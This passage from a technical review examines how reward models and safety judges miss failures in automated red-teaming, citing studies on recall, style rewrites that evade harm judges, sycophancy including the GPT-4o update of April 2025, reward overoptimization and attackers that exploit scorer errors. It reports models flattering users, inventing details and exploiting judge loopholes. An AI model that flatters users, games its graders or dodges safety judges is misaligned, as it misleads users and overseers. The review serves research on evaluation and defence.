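| Every removed failure returns in an unflagged form | 9,600 | 10,000 | 0% | 4% |
| Half of the unflagged failures disappear too | 1,000 | 1,400 | 86% | 29% |

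The reward model flags 400 failures in every row, so this count is the same whether there was a large improvement or none. In *MART*, violations fell much further when judged by the reward model than when judged by people. Either a drop in the reward model's recall or a drop in its false alarms would explain this gap.

A recall figure from before training can therefore be badly out of date afterwards. A developer who still relied on the 80% figure would divide 400 by 0.8 and estimate 500 real failures instead of 2,400. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of error rates for several models requires a "judge-invariance assumption", meaning that the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. That assumption often fails in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of LLM judges depended heavily on which model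 was attacked, and that many judges were close to random guessing.

### Harms outside the label set

Most of the evidence on what scorers miss comes from harm classifiers and LLM judges, not from reward models in the strict sense. The simplest misses are harms nobody trained the scorer to detect.

*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 moderation systems on rules drawn from more than 150 policy documents. (*Poly-Guard* is a set of test data, not the PolyGuard classifier in the table above.) Language models wrote texts that broke each rule and similar texts that complied with it. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 12.7% of the violations in social media messages, 0.3% of those in law and none in finance. OpenAI's older text moderation service caught 7.1% in social media messages and none in law or finance. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86.0% of the violations in finance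 and 74.3% in law, so it was possible to detect most of the violations that the other two services missed in those fields.

Much of the test consists of requests and statements instead of chatbot replies, so these percentages don't measure the recall of a red-teaming search. They are better evidence of which subjects each system covers. Coverage can also change between versions of a classifier. On misinformation under Instagram's rules, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.045 for the first Llama Guard to 0.692 for Llama Guard 4. A developer who repeated an old search with the new version might find failures that the old version missed.

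An LLM judge has no fixed label set, but its standard for harm may still be unclear outside the obvious cases. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges rate GPT-4o mini's replies to two groups of prompts. The first covered violence, crime and similar subjects, and the second automated decisions about people and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most replies in the second group unsafe, on the grounds that such advice is inappropriate for a language model. GPT-4o mini, judging its own replies, gave all of them the same safety verdict. Most judges were also less consistent on the second group when the same reply appeared in different languages. The study had no correct labels to compare with, so it measured consistency, not recall. But when judges disagree this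 much, a search with one of them will find failures that a search with another would pass.

### Harms that depend on facts or context

A scorer can miss a false statement that is politely worded. Meta's BlenderBot, for example, told a user that some considered a Dutch politician a terrorist. The wording isn't offensive, so a scorer has to know who she is to recognize the problem.

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 68 conversations from publicly reported chatbot failures, including this one. Misinformation was the most common problem, accounting for more than a third of the incidents reviewed. The researchers ran ten moderation systems on the conversations. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 8 of the 68 and Google's Perspective flagged 7. LLM Guard, which combines several detectors, flagged 52, but it also flagged 35 of the 68 corrected versions. The researchers attribute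 the misses to the systems' lack of facts, their poor handling of conversations, and company-specific rules, such as which promises a chatbot may make to customers.

General language models did much better. GPT-4o caught 61 of the 68, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51, with at most five false alarms each. They received the whole conversation and a list of hazards, so many of the other systems' misses came from the input those systems received or from what their makers designed them to detect. But Le Jeune and colleagues had based the list on the same kind of incidents, which gave these models an advantage that a developer looking for unknown failures wouldn't have.

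Sometimes the conversation doesn't contain the information needed to judge a reply. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025), OpenAI's o3 rated health and financial advice from three chatbots on a seven-point safety scale. The average was about 5 ("safe") when o3 knew nothing about the user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the same replies when it also had the profile of a highly vulnerable user. If a reply is safe for one person and dangerous for another, a score $h(x,y)$ based only on the prompt and reply must be wrong for one of them.

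Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check these ratings against human ones, and a profile full of hardships may have made o3 too strict. The chatbots hadn't seen the profiles, so their advice was arguably reasonable given the information they had, although they could have asked for more. In a second experiment, adding facts about the user to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it.

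### Harms spread over several turns

The same limit applies to a scorer that reads only the latest message. In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test harm classifiers on pairs of dialogues that end with the same message but differ in the earlier turns. If that message is harmful in one dialogue and harmless in the other, a scorer that reads only that message can't get both right. They also cite earlier work in which a classifier's recall on identity-based abuse fell from 60.1% to 25.3% when recognizing the abuse required earlier context. Perez and colleagues found that classifiers that ignored the dialogue history, such as Perspective, had poor accuracy on their chatbot data.

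A search that sends only one prompt may never trigger the failure. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) compared asking for a harmful result in one message with working towards it over several turns. The harm score rose from 9.9% to 86.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.8% to 42.4% for Qwen3 4B. For GPT-5 mini it rose from zero to 14.4%, so even a perfect scorer would have found nothing in the single-message test.

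Such failures also occur without a malicious plan. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behavior, includes 229 real conversations in which the first violation comes after the opening turn. The conversations were chosen for this pattern, so the number doesn't show how common it is.

Longer conversations can be easier to judge. In tests by Kang and colleagues, 12 of 14 systems did better on conversations about code than on single statements or instructions about it, and 13 of 14 did better on conversations about cybersecurity. The extra turns gave them more evidence of what the user wanted. A scorer that reads the whole conversation can therefore catch some of these missed failures, if the attacker can carry on a conversation.

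### Changes of style

A scorer can also miss a harm it normally detects when the text takes an unfamiliar form. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 replies, half of which a majority of three human annotators had labelled harmful. A language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a news report and a story, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Human labels for the rewritten replies agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The table gives the miss rates of four safety judges, all language models fine-tuned to detect harm.

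| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose the most, by 24 percentage points on stories. There were only 50 harmful replies, so that is 12 more misses, and WildGuard had 5 more. Llama Guard missed no more stories than originals, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. The stories were not meant to deceive the judges, and Eiras and colleagues found that deliberate attacks could make some judges pass every harmful reply.

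The task can hide harmful content in a similar way. Yang and colleagues describe a request to translate a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers. YuFeng-XGuard passed the chatbot's faithful translation, apparently because translation is a harmless task, while another classifier, MD-Judge, flagged it. Whether this is a miss depends on the policy. Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation of harmful content as unsafe, but many users would expect a translator to translate the sentence faithfully.

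It is similarly unclear whether instructions in the stories' literary prose would be as useful to a criminal as a numbered list, because the annotators judged only whether the text was harmful. If they would be, an attacker rewarded by the HarmBench classifier has an incentive to avoid prompts that lead to harmful stories, since the classifier scores the same content higher as a list.

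## Why do the model and its reward model miss the same things?

A reward model's misses matter more when the policy often gives the replies it misses. Shared misses are more likely because the policy and reward model learn from the same human raters and often start from the same or similar pretrained models. Training also moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, and unless developers keep retraining the reward model, it has to score replies unlike those it learned from.

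### The same human raters

Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but their consistent mistakes don't. If most raters overlook invented citations, or like replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score such replies highly and the policy learns to write them. More comparisons from the same raters would only teach the reward model the same mistakes more precisely.

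*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) compared a public reward model with the human choices in its training data, 160,800 pairs of replies that Anthropic collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of the pairs, the reward model scored the reply that the rater had rejected higher, even after training on them.

The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels matched the raters' choices on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the raters both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both times. The two models had been developed separately, yet they tended to disagree with the raters on the same pairs.

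Revel and colleagues attribute part of this to noise in the labels. If a rater picked the worse reply by accident, a good reward model should score the other reply higher. But the two models may also have learned the same wrong standard for what is harmless, and then checking one against the other wouldn't reveal the mistake. Revel and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations because human labels are their main standard.

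### Sycophancy in reward models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

To see whether human preferences were a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors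 of being preferred. But no feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained this reward model on human comparisons for helpfulness and AI comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

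The reward model scored the reply that agreed with a false belief above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. An attacker rewarded for eliciting low-scoring replies would therefore have received a higher reward on these prompts when the target gave a bare correction than when it persuasively confirmed the false belief.

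The test was deliberately hard: each agreeing reply was the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples, so it was much more convincing than ordinary flattery. A bare correction may also lose because it is unhelpful, which would be a reasonable preference in other circumstances.

The difficulty levels provide more direct evidence that the two models miss the same things. Sharma and colleagues based the levels on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. The reward model therefore did worst on the claims that the policy trained against it was most likely to get wrong. But crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also chose the explained correction less reliably on the harder misconceptions. Some of these claims may sound plausible to everyone, which would make the raters a common cause of both models' errors.

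Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly adjusted its feedback to please users and repeated their mistakes. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out.

### How much do people prefer agreement?

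Later evidence suggests that human raters favor agreement only weakly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to grade how much replies in three preference datasets agreed with the user. They also recorded whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a true statement isn't sycophantic. The judge matched human labels on about 92% of test examples.

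The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

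Most often, the two replies agreed with the user equally. When they differed, which one people preferred depended heavily on the dataset. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, voters often preferred replies that endorsed invalid moral claims. The raters for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly preferred replies that didn't.

These results weaken the explanation that people generally reward flattery, but they don't rule out human data as a cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model may be trained on many valid claims where agreement is right, and learn a broader association between agreement and reward. It would then favor sycophantic replies even if the raters had made no mistakes.

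An LLM judge can introduce the same preference without any raters. In another experiment, the researchers had a judge turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then trained a small Llama model against them for 1,000 steps. The model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria suppressed the same values. The effect was small, and the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased wrong agreement and sometimes reduced it.

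### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

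OpenAI had several ways to catch the problem before release.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No warning reported |
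| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some testers found it slightly "off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

No evaluation used to decide on the release measured sycophancy specifically. The A/B tests were especially weak evidence because they counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please users at their expense would probably do well on such a test.

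The safety evaluations focused on people trying to misuse the model, but sycophancy affects ordinary users asking for advice. OpenAI doesn't describe an automated red-teaming search in this case, but a search rewarded for finding low user ratings would have had the same weakness as the A/B tests, because users tended to like the sycophantic responses. Only the expert testers gave a warning, and OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B tests had responded well.

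### The same pretrained model

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score. The reward model keeps some of the original model's preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single-word answers to 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever.

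For positive questions like this one, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to the words before any instruction training.

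Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stabilized about a third of the way through a run on roughly 77,000 comparisons. With about 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap was much smaller. But reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models had a large gap even after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the original model's abilities.

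A policy built on the same pretrained model can get such a preference twice. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the exact solution for training the policy has the same form as the one for the attacker:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the reward model $r$ may both favor the same reply because they have a common origin. If the reference model gives one reply twice as often as another, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the trained policy will give that reply about 15 times as often. The penalty normally protects against errors in the reward model by keeping the policy close to the reference model, but it can't correct an error that both models share.

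Christian and colleagues showed that a reward model can inherit a bias. They measured preferences among words, not whether the reward model recognizes harm, so their results don't show how often an inherited bias causes the model and its reward model to miss the same harm.

### Correlated errors between language models

Studies of multiple-choice questions measure shared mistakes more directly, although they test general language models instead of reward models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

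On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on an average of 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Random choices among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after accounting for company and architecture.

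Some of the agreement on wrong answers comes from the questions, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was tempting. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, and on seven of those, at least 36 chose the same answer. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions like these.

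Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer when each picks according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what that probability would be if the models had the same accuracies but made independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If they agree 80% of the time, CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

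Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. They then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

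To see what this means for red-teaming, suppose that a judge answers each question for itself and passes any reply that matches its own answer. The probability that it passes a wrong reply is then

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{target wrong}) = P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{target wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

If the judge is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the target, and picks randomly among three wrong options, it passes only 3.3% of the target's errors. If it is instead wrong on half the questions that the target gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the target on 60% of those, it passes 30% of the target's errors, although its overall accuracy can still be 90%. Kim and colleagues' 60% is an estimate only of how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. A developer would also need to measure how often their particular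 judge is wrong on the questions that their target gets wrong.

Both studies tested knowledge and reasoning instead of safety, and used models that are now old. Two models that make the same error about a medication would probably both miss bad advice based on that error. The results are weaker evidence of whether both would miss an insult.

### Training towards what the reward model overrates

The shared misses described so far come from what the two models had in common before reinforcement learning, but optimization can create more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and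 then optimized a policy against the proxies. Because the gold model defined true quality, they could measure it as easily as the proxy score.

They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks one. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores closely followed these formulas:

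$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ the later decline, so $\beta$ is not the penalty weight used earlier. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. After the peak, training makes the replies worse on average but still raises their proxy scores. An attacker looking for low proxy scores would therefore find fewer failures as the policy got worse.

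Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose true quality and the proxy's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A reply chosen for a proxy score 4 points above average will then have an expected true quality 2 points above average, so expected quality still rises with the score, at half the rate.

Gao and colleagues attribute overoptimization mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, so the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers much longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A larger policy started out better but overoptimized by about the same amount. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

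These experiments involved no mistakes by human raters, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so overoptimization can occur even with perfect labels. The gold score measured general quality rather than safety, so harmful replies could start to increase at a different point.

Later work found the same pattern with other methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' results, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for reply length did not remove the overoptimization.

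Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the improvement in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among replies, and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit and risks overoptimization.

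The researchers tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. True reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Raising the number of comparisons, $M$, from 30,000 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 11%. A developer can therefore make overoptimization less likely by collecting more data, but each further improvement takes many more comparisons.

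Researchers can also find what a reward model overrates before training a policy against it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose features that might raise scores and rewrite replies to add or remove each one. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major reward model benchmark at the time, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge which version was better. Of the 17 suspected biases that reached the final test, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

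One experiment used questions about plausible events that never happened. Adding specific invented details to a reply raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, but Claude chose the version with those details in only about 16% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2.52-point lead predicts that the detailed version would be chosen about 93% of the time. Training a policy against this reward model would strongly reward inventing details, and an automated search for low-scoring replies would tend to miss them. In some conversations, the reward model also gave higher scores to replies with three spaces between words.

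### A reward model trained on old replies

If unfamiliar replies cause much of the overoptimization, retraining the reward model on the policy's current replies should help, and many developers already do this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the approach over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between them, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model and a new policy.

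In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and keeping all the earlier comparisons along with the new ones gave the best results. But the improvements got smaller after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method.

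Wolf and colleagues found that starting each new policy from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable option. When they continued from the previous policy instead, the model often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a newer reward model. A developer who updates the reward model but continues from the old policy may therefore keep some of the failures the old reward model encouraged.

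The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the proxy. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's labels were correct by definition. New comparisons from human raters would help with unfamiliar replies, but they would repeat any mistakes the raters consistently make. If the policy had learned to write persuasive falsehoods, raters who couldn't detect them would approve of the new replies too.

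### Is judging easier than generating?

One argument against expecting many shared misses is that recognizing a bad answer is often easier than writing a good one. Someone who can't write a good poem may still recognize a bad one. If the same is true of language models, a reward model could catch its policy's failures even though both have the same origins.

Some of the evidence above supports this. Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't change the policy, so any improvement must come from the reward model's choices. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose at first, so a proxy could pick out better replies from those the policy wrote. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to be sycophantic and used Claude 2's reward model to choose among its replies. The chosen replies were less sycophantic on average than the model's usual ones.

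A reward model may also have the necessary knowledge but not use it. When Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, the same reward model selected truthful replies more often. This kind of miss may be relatively easy to correct, because the correction doesn't require a more capable reward model.

On the hardest misconceptions, however, the model wrote truthful replies more often than the reward model chose them. Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 replies to each prompt from the sycophantic model. A scorer that always preferred the truth would have left about 25% of the final replies sycophantic, so the model had written at least one truthful reply for the other 75% of these misconceptions. When Claude 2's reward model chose, about 75% of the final replies were sycophantic. In roughly half the cases, the reward model therefore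 chose a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was available.

A judge also has little advantage when judging an answer requires the same knowledge as writing one. Kim and colleagues marked models' answers against another model's answers, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they made some of the same errors as that model. Their experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge reads a reply and checks its reasoning. The judges in Goel and colleagues' study did read the replies and still favored models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues suggest that a judge may benefit more from answers being easier to check than to write when it differs from the model that wrote them, but they did not test this.

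The advantage is therefore likely to be greatest for failures that are visible in the text, such as insults or self-contradictions. It is smaller when the scorer has to know whether a medical claim is true. Because training mostly removes the failures that the reward model recognizes, the reward model can be much less accurate on the failures that remain than on ordinary pairs of replies.

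## How does the search come to fool the scorer instead of breaking the model?

The attacker gets the same reward for a false alarm as for a real failure. If false alarms are easier to produce, training shifts the attacker towards prompts that cause them. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring. The developer sees a rising success rate and may conclude that the search is finding more weaknesses in the target.

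### How false alarms take over

Suppose an attacker writes disguised requests half the time and openly hateful requests the other half. The target misbehaves on 5% of the disguised requests. The scorer catches 90% of those failures and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable replies, so a disguised request earns an average reward of 0.055. The target refuses every hateful request, but the scorer flags 30% of the refusals because they repeat words from the request, so a hateful request earns an average reward of 0.30.

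With a KL weight of $\beta = 0.05$, the exact solution for the attacker multiplies the ratio of hateful to disguised requests by $e^{(0.300-0.0545)/0.05}$, or about 136.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful requests, as a share of prompts | 50% | 99% |
| Replies that the scorer flags | 18% | 30% |
| Replies that are real failures | 2.5% | 0.04% |
| Flagged replies that are real failures | 13% | 0.1% |

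The measured failure rate rises by two thirds while the true rate falls almost to zero. A stronger penalty would reduce the effect. With $\beta = 0.5$, the attacker would write hateful requests only 62% of the time, but the same penalty would also limit a search for real failures.

The outcome depends on the target as well as the scorer. If the target complied with half of the disguised requests, they would score about 0.46, and the same attacker training would lead to real failures. Better safety training for the target therefore makes the scorer's errors a larger share of what the attacker can find.

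Reward hacking and mode collapse can each occur without the other. An attacker can write thousands of versions of one prompt that really does break the target, and a varied set of prompts can all exploit the scorer. Reward hacking also differs from ordinary grading errors. Any imperfect scorer will wrongly flag some replies to prompts that nobody has optimized, and these errors become reward hacking when training increases the share of the reward that comes from them. An error rate measured only at the end of a run can't show this increase, because the rate may have been just as high at the start.

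### Which errors does training exploit first?

A scorer may have many flaws that an attacker never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using models that answer math problems rather than attack other models. An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference answer and supplied the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept meaningless answers, like a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

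A flaw can affect training only if the model sometimes produces the meaningless answer and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the two probabilities:

$$\text{exposure} = P(\text{model produces the pattern}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

They measured exposure for 14 patterns before training began. In 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, the model began to exploit a pattern, and each time it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those 12 runs. In 5 of the 12, the first pattern exploited was neither the one the model produced most often nor the one the judge accepted most often.

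A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. Models exploited a judge with 0.979 accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 0.933 accuracy in only one run of three.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The researchers trained the models with GRPO. In a group of eight answers to the same problem, of which the judge accepts a share $q$, an accepted answer gets an advantage (its weight in the update) of

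$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An accepted answer's normalized advantage is about 2.5 if the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, and about 0.5 if it accepts six. On a hard problem, a meaningless answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so it has a large influence on the update. Its influence is smaller on an easy problem, where several correct answers also earn rewards.

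Red-teaming a well-defended target probably resembles the hard problems, because real failures are rare and a false alarm may be the only success in its group. But a red-teaming attacker writes at most part of the text that has to fool the scorer. It has to find a prompt for which the target's reply causes a false alarm, so exposure also depends on what the target writes.

The experiment is better evidence of which flaw a model exploits first than of how common exploitation is. The untrained model produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added the patterns to its fine-tuning data. When they didn't, they saw no exploitation in 300 training steps.

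### Searching GPT-3 for false statements

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran one of the clearest tests of reward hacking in red-teaming. They looked for prompts that made text-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, write obviously false statements. The attacker was GPT-2 large, a much smaller model. Its reward was a classifier's confidence that the target model's text was false, plus a bonus for prompts that differed from one another.

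They repeated the attack with classifiers trained on three sets of labels. One set came from CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims marked true or false. Training on CREAK matches the usual practice of using a scorer built for another purpose.

For the other two, the researchers collected 20,000 statements from the target. Two contractors labeled each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither, and they agreed on 60.5% of the statements. The researchers had added "neither" after seeing that many statements were vague, obscure or matters of opinion. ChatGPT then labeled the same statements with the same options.

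The table shows how accurate the classifiers were on held-out examples and how often they classified the target's text as false before and after the attack.

| Source of labels | Accuracy on true, false and neither | Classified as false before | Classified as false after | What the attack produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 78%, 75%, no such label | 61% | 95% | Offensive text and descriptions of violence |
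| People | 90%, 44%, 19% | 30% | 74% | Text about US politics |
| ChatGPT | 87%, 63%, 58% | 17% | 76% | Offensive text or code-like nonsense |

All three attacks worked as measured by the classifiers, but Casper and colleagues found no apparent tendency towards falsehood in the text from the CREAK attack. Most of it made no claim that could be true or false. The CREAK classifier had only two labels, so it had to assign one of them even to such text, and the attackers found text that it labeled "false".

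This classifier was already unreliable before the attack. It classified 61% of the target's statements as false, although people had labeled 60% of them as true, so at least a third of the statements it flagged were ones people had labeled true. Training then moved the attackers from these ordinary errors to text much further from what the researchers wanted.

Casper and colleagues credit the "neither" label with making the classifier based on human labels harder to hack. But ChatGPT used this label too, and the attackers still fooled the classifier trained on its labels. ChatGPT agreed with people on only 54% of the statements, and on only about a quarter of those that people had labeled false. Its classifier therefore learned a different standard of falsehood.

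The classifier trained on human labels was the least accurate of the three on false statements, yet the attackers it scored produced the most relevant results. Their prompts mentioned Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia, and the target continued them with text resembling political misinformation. As in the experiments with math problems, accuracy on held-out examples did not predict how well a scorer would withstand optimization.

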